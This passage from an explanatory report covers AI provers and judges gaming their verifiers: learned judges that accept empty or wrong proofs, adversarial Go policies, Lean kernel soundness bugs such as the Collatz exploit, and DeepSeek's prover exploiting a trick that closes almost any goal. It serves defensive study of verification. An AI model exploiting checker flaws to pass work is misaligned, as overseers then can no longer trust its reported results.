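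Experts who graded the highest-scoring proofs still found complete solutions to 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. All 20 had passed the 64 checks. On the remaining problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is the best evidence here that a learned judge can stay reliable under a large search, but the sample is small. Even if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 were right.

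*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter prover against a rubric judge based on GPT-OSS-20B. A different judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the prover at 40.0% on a set of Olympiad-style problems with single attempts and at 56.9% with a search that used about 22 times as many tokens. An experienced member of the team reviewed a sample of proofs, agreed with Gemini on most of them and found no clear reward hacking. The one large disagreement was over a proof produced with extra search, which Gemini rated much too highly despite an algebraic error.

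Neither team had experts grade proofs at increasing search budgets. Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on problems with final answers, and experts rejected a larger share of the answers that took more attempts. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) shows why such grading matters for research. Models made three passes over 200 randomly chosen conjectures, and a reviewing model accepted 80% to 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two passes. It accepted all 17 from the third pass, which covered conjectures left unresolved by the first two. Without expert review, we can't tell whether those 17 were better or only more convincing to the reviewing model.

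### A superhuman evaluator with a blind spot

Evidence from the game of Go suggests that even much better judges may still have errors a model can find. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a tree search to choose moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat it, and they won more than 97% of their games. The opponents didn't play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

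KataGo's weakness persisted after its developers trained it against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same trick, so the programs had not learned to counter it in general.

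The comparison with judges is imperfect. An attacker in Go can steer the game over many moves, whereas a judge usually sees one finished answer. The attackers also had no realistic chance of beating KataGo by playing well, so training could reward them only for exploiting its errors. A model that can often answer correctly has less to gain from cheating, except on problems it can't solve, where it is in much the same position as the attackers. A judge's mistakes are also harder to detect than KataGo's, because a loss can be determined from the rules of Go, but there is no automatic way to tell that a judge has accepted a wrong answer.

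### Retraining, combining and reasoning longer

Developers can retrain a judge on the attacks that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually left no real reasoning, and labelled these openings as wrong. They then added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On questions from many subjects, the retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with people on normal answers. On another set of questions, the larger judge accepted empty responses up to 5.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the judge on new feedback k times during a run should add β × d × log k to true quality. This means going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four, but they didn't test the formula.

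Combining verdicts helps most when the errors are random. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small judges were at most about 10% less accurate than the strongest models but up to 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again. Averaging can remove such inconsistency. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), one verdict from a judge had a correlation of 0.563 with human grades on 90 proofs. Averaging five verdicts raised this to 0.726, and adding a different judge raised it above 0.8. Voting improved GPT-5's accuracy on *The Open Proof Corpus* only from 89.3% to 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues found that neither voting nor written reasoning was a reliable defence against empty responses, and that both could make matters worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better.

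More reasoning can help if it forces the judge to check every step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested this on ten flawed proofs and eleven valid ones. Judges that read each proof as a whole missed the errors, while the step-by-step system found all ten. It also rejected three of the valid proofs. One of those three divided by numbers that the problem's stated conditions allowed to be zero. Experts in the field assume they aren't zero, but Lean would also have required someone to state that assumption.

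## Can loopholes be repaired faster than search finds them?

Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it, according to the postmortem that skybrian-links quotes. But a prover can exploit a flaw from when it finds it until its own harness receives the fix, and that can take far longer than an hour.

### De Moura's case for a small kernel

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that repair will outpace search. The kernel is small, so it contains a finite number of bugs, and each fix is permanent. A false proof also has to get past several independently written kernels.

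Suppose a kernel has three flaws, and a prover's samples hit them once in a million, once in 100 million and once in 10 billion attempts. The search will almost certainly find the most frequently hit flaw first. Fixing that flaw cuts the leak rate by a factor of about 100, and fixing the next one does the same again. Test suites don't improve like this, because the leap-year program that stores its answers can pass each new test by storing one more answer.

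The example assumes that the prover and the kernel stay the same. A better prover may find the last flaw once in a million attempts instead of once in 10 billion. New versions of Lean can also introduce new bugs, as 4.19.0 did with `#print axioms`.

A fix also protects only the kernel it is applied to. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs, has a test called `nested-unused-param`. Judging by its name, it covers the flaw behind the Collatz proof. In late November 2026, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected this test, but the checker metalean-fast accepted it. People who write new kernels can repeat old mistakes, although the arena now makes this one easy to notice.

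In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), De Moura is quoted as saying of the Collatz exploit, "This is going to keep happening." He added that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. These comments are compatible with his argument, because better tools can find bugs faster even as the number left shrinks. The cluster of fixes in July and August 2026 doesn't show how many are left.

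### The record before and after July

In March 2026, de Moura could say that every known bug had been caught by at least one independent kernel. The Collatz proof then passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. An up-to-date version would have rejected the proof, so his claim remained strictly true.

Earlier in 2026, Joachim Breitner counted three serious and complete kernels in the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026): the official one, lean4lean and nanoda. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's flaw, and nanoda had its own flaw until about 21 July. Kumar published his proof only a few days later, on 25 July. Anyone who had combined the two flaws a week earlier could probably have got a false proof past all three kernels.

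Lean4lean's failure was predictable. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Other checkers are also derived from existing ones. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda. The number of kernels that accept a proof therefore overstates how many independent checks it has passed.

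In *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, the developers promise to invest in more testing and more independent kernels, and urge anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### How much belongs in a kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz exploit in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* As readers discuss it on Hacker News, his more basic objection is that Lean and the similar proof assistant Rocq put too much into the kernel, including recursive functions and inductive types. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

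HOL Light, another proof assistant, instead has a kernel of about 500 lines in one file. When a user wants a recursive function, code outside the kernel builds it from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step. A bug in that code may prevent the user from defining the function, but it can't create a false theorem.

Bugs in Lean's handling of nested inductive types support Paulson's objection. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that Lean's kernel temporarily turns these types into mutual inductive types, which are several types defined together. The Collatz bug and the name clash involving `_nested` were both in this conversion, so two of the five soundness fixes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) concerned a feature that HOL Light would handle outside its kernel.

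Lean's design suits its users, who want proofs they can store. Many also want the proofs to contain programs that can run. The kernel keeps stored proofs short by evaluating recursive functions itself, so they don't have to spell out every step of a calculation. If Lean moved nested types out of the kernel, proofs that use them would probably become longer and slower to check. Paulson is right that this design exposes Lean to more bugs, but stored proofs also let people write other kernels and recheck old results.

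### When do two leak rates multiply?

Suppose the official kernel wrongly accepts a fraction a of a prover's samples, and a second kernel wrongly accepts a fraction b. The chance that both accept the same wrong proof is

a × (the chance that the second kernel accepts a false proof that the first has accepted).

If the kernels fail independently, the part in brackets is b. Two kernels that each let through one sample in a million then jointly let through one in a trillion. But if the second kernel accepts 1% of the false proofs that the first accepts, the joint rate is one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times higher.

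Even the trillion figure holds only if the prover has to hit both flaws in one sample. A model that can test each kernel separately needs about a million tries to find each flaw, or about two million in total, and can then try to combine them.

Some pairs of flaws cannot be combined. If only the official kernel wrongly accepts one expression and only nanoda wrongly accepts another, a proof that contains both will fail in both kernels. The July flaws could be combined because the official kernel never checked the expression in question, so only nanoda had to wrongly accept it. A missing check in one kernel is therefore especially dangerous, because only the other kernel can catch the error.

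The result also depends on which verdicts the prover trains on. If its reward comes only from the official kernel, training may favour an exploit of that kernel, but a second kernel outside training should still reject most of the false proofs. If the reward requires both kernels to accept, far fewer false proofs will get through, but the second kernel can no longer catch those that do. Developers could train against two kernels and keep a third for auditing. An exploit of all three would then be unlikely, as long as the third kernel doesn't share the others' flaws and the model can't test its proofs against that kernel.

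### Programs that fail together

Engineers studied this problem long before AI provers existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions written separately from the same specification.

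The individual versions were extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Ganssle quotes the original conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem the programmers solved. The follow-up study also suggests that minor differences in how people develop the versions would not prevent many of the shared failures.

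Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics of misrepresenting their work. The experiment shows that people can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates, but extra versions can still help. In the earlier example, a second kernel that catches 99% of the first one's false accepts reduces them by a factor of 100.

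Knight and Leveson also didn't choose their inputs to make several versions fail together, whereas a search that earns its reward only when every kernel accepts selects for such inputs. The blog microkerneldude criticises safety certifiers for a similar mistake. They traditionally assume that faults are random, rare and independent, which suits physical parts but ignores systematic attacks.

The results of the Lean Kernel Arena show a similar pattern. Nine of its 36 entries, many of which are experiments, accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. The five invalid proofs with "nested" in their names accounted for 16 of the 29 false accepts, when an even spread would have given them one or two. Six entries accepted the same one of these five proofs. Two pairs among the six have closely related names and may be variants of the same program, but even then four different programs made the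 same mistake.

These numbers suggest that almost everyone finds nested types difficult, so separate authors tend to make mistakes in the same place. They don't measure how often kernels fail in normal use, because people write such tests to expose difficult cases. 22 of the entries accepted all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and none of the invalid proofs.

Writing another version used to be expensive, so the method was used mainly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. For example, AI coding agents wrote the kernel described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* in a new programming language. Although the kernel is described as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", it accepted two of the invalid proofs,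 including the one that five other entries also accepted. If the same few models write most new kernels, using a different programming language may do little to make the kernels' errors independent.

### How long a repair really takes

The one-hour fix for the Collatz bug was not unusual. When Trail of Bits reported the string-slicing bug, a developer proposed a fix for the memory problem within 90 minutes, and the team merged it after about three hours. The remaining mismatch between the compiled code and the logical definition took five days to fix.

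The bugs were much older. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the Collatz exploit. Kumar's proof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem, but three more days still passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report. Nobody would look so closely at one false proof among millions in a training run.

Suppose an AI prover makes a million attempts a day and one in 100,000 exploits a flaw in Lean, producing ten false accepts a day. If Lean's developers fix the flaw an hour after it is reported, that hour adds less than one false accept. But if the prover's developers take a week to notice the exploit and another month to update their harness, about 370 false accepts accumulate, and a faster fix from Lean's developers would hardly change that total.

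News of a fix also spreads slowly. On 2 August, Brossard wrote in an advisory that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean 4.32.2 had included it since 28 July. Brossard also complained that Lean had no private channel for reporting security problems. As a result, anyone could study the exploit while many users still ran vulnerable versions. Public reports help defenders learn from each other, but an AI model with internet access can also read them.

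### What else has to change

**Updating the harness.** Many teams keep using one version of Lean because a new one can break existing proofs. Lean 4.33.0, for example, has a long list of breaking changes. DeepSeek's harness still used version 4.9.0 in 2025, and its prover exploited that version's suppression of warnings, which later versions had already fixed. According to documentation from before July 2026, the comparator in AXLE, an online proof-checking service, supported only Lean 4.21.0. Automatic updates would shorten the delay, but they could expose teams to attacks on the distribution of proof checkers. A reader on Hacker News expects models to make such attacks more often than they find soundness bugs.

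Running `#print axioms` on old proofs exposes those that rely on `sorry` or on a faulty result from compiled code, but it doesn't catch proofs that exploit kernel bugs. When Brossard used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 equals 1, Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

Comparator protects against altered statements, forbidden axioms and code that tampers with the checking process, but its final verdict comes from a kernel. According to a description of comparator at Ecosyste.ms, an exploit that makes the kernel accept a bad proof would also work against comparator. The Lean Language Reference calls comparator combined with external checkers the "Gold Standard", but the sample settings at Reservoir leave nanoda, an external checker, switched off. A team that copies those settings would miss the main protection against a kernel bug.

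A patch stops new false proofs but leaves the old ones in the library or the training data. Finding them requires rechecking old proofs with the repaired kernel. When Brossard ran Lean's own replay tool on the proof that 0 equals 1, the tool accepted the proof again because it used the same faulty kernel. Anyone who finds false proofs also has to deal with models already trained on them, since a model can keep producing proofs that rely on a flaw after the flaw is fixed, as DeepSeek's prover did.

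### Which proofs have people rechecked?

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* rechecked Mathlib, the most important library, whose exported proofs fill 112 million lines. The repaired official kernel, version 4.35.0, accepted all of them in about 34 minutes of computing time, according to the arena's *Checker "official"*. The fastest checker took 63 seconds. Of the 36 entries, 25 accepted Mathlib, so its proofs don't seem to depend on any of the flaws that developers repaired in July and August. The official kernel also accepted Lean's standard library and CSLib, a computer science library.

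At least one major AI result has gone through the same process. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains Lean proofs that certain equations of fluid motion, with suitable starting conditions and outside forces, have no solution that stays smooth forever. The arena has a large test with a matching name, `navier-stokes-euler`, which 27 entries accepted. Lean4lean rejected it, probably wrongly, since it also rejected six other valid tests. A user who relied on lean4lean alone would still have to find out why it disagreed with the others.

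The arena has no test for Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, so its results don't show whether the repaired kernels accept that proof. For all these projects, rechecking a proof can't reveal a mistranslated theorem.

Old proofs outside large libraries are harder to recheck because someone has to keep the exported proof or update the source for a newer version of Lean. Some checkers also depend on particular versions. Lean4lean, for example, compares Lean's basic definitions with those it expects. Brossard warns that companies using Lean proofs to certify safety-critical products would have to revalidate those proofs with a repaired kernel before anyone could rely on them.

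### Five conditions for repair

Lean's developers could repair the kernel because they had several advantages that other verifiers may lack.

People mostly agree on what a correct kernel is, and everyone agrees that it must never accept False. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, divided correctness into two claims. The first is that everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory. The second is that this theory has a model in set theory, so False can't be one of its theorems. He worried more about the first, because a large program has plenty of room for trivial errors. Some details are still unsettled. Breitner found the specification for external checkers unclear, and the arena lists 30 tests without an expected result.

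A proof of False also shows unmistakably that something is wrong. Nobody could defend the short proof of False that Gopinathan extracted from Kumar's claimed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, though some people might have believed the refutation itself. Because the kernel always returns the same result for the same input, developers could use this short proof to locate the missing check. Other people could write independent kernels because Lean exports proofs in a documented format. Rechecking past proofs also takes little compute.

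The weaker verifiers meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | Unit tests | Simulators | Learned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of correctness | Partly. A clear written rule can settle a disputed case, but most descriptions leave some cases open. | Partly. Equations define the right calculation and experiments show what really happens, but engineers still have to decide how much error is acceptable. | Rarely. Experts disagree about many answers, and the judge learned only from examples of their verdicts. |
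| Unmistakable alarm | Rarely. A wrong program that passes looks the same as a correct one. | Sometimes. A result that breaks a law of physics is an alarm, but slightly wrong friction gives believable results. | Rarely. Accepting a blank answer is an alarm, but accepting a persuasive wrong argument isn't. |
| A fault that people can locate | Usually. A wrong program that passes shows which behaviour the tests failed to check. | Partly. Engineers can trace a coding error, but a failed prototype may reflect several approximations at once. | No. Researchers can find phrases that fool a judge, but no single line of code causes the mistake. |
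| Independent reimplementation | Partly. Another team can write new tests, but it may misread the same description or forget the same case. | Partly. A second program can expose coding errors, but it will repeat model errors if it uses the same equations. | Weakly. Developers can train another judge, but models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. |
| Cheap rechecking of past outputs | Usually. A computer can run new tests on saved programs, although large projects take longer. | Partly. A computer can repeat simulations, but someone has to build and measure prototypes again. | Partly. A new judge can regrade everything quickly, but only people can confirm whether its verdicts are better. |

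The lack of a signal that a loophole exists matters most, because nobody starts to repair a loophole they haven't noticed. With test suites, for example, adding a new test is usually easy once someone has found a wrong program that passes, but finding that program may require a reference solution and hours of human review.

Developers can detect when a model exploits loopholes by mixing in tasks that have no correct answer, as ImpossibleBench does for code. The same method could work for a judge if developers included requests to prove claims known to be false. But it detects only the tricks that the model also uses on those tasks.

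Lean makes this kind of alarm especially easy to build. AlphaProof already tries to prove or disprove each of its training statements. If the harness accepts both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, something in its trusted base has failed. Nobody has to know in advance which answer was right. A trick such as DeepSeek's, which closes almost any goal, would soon trigger this alarm.
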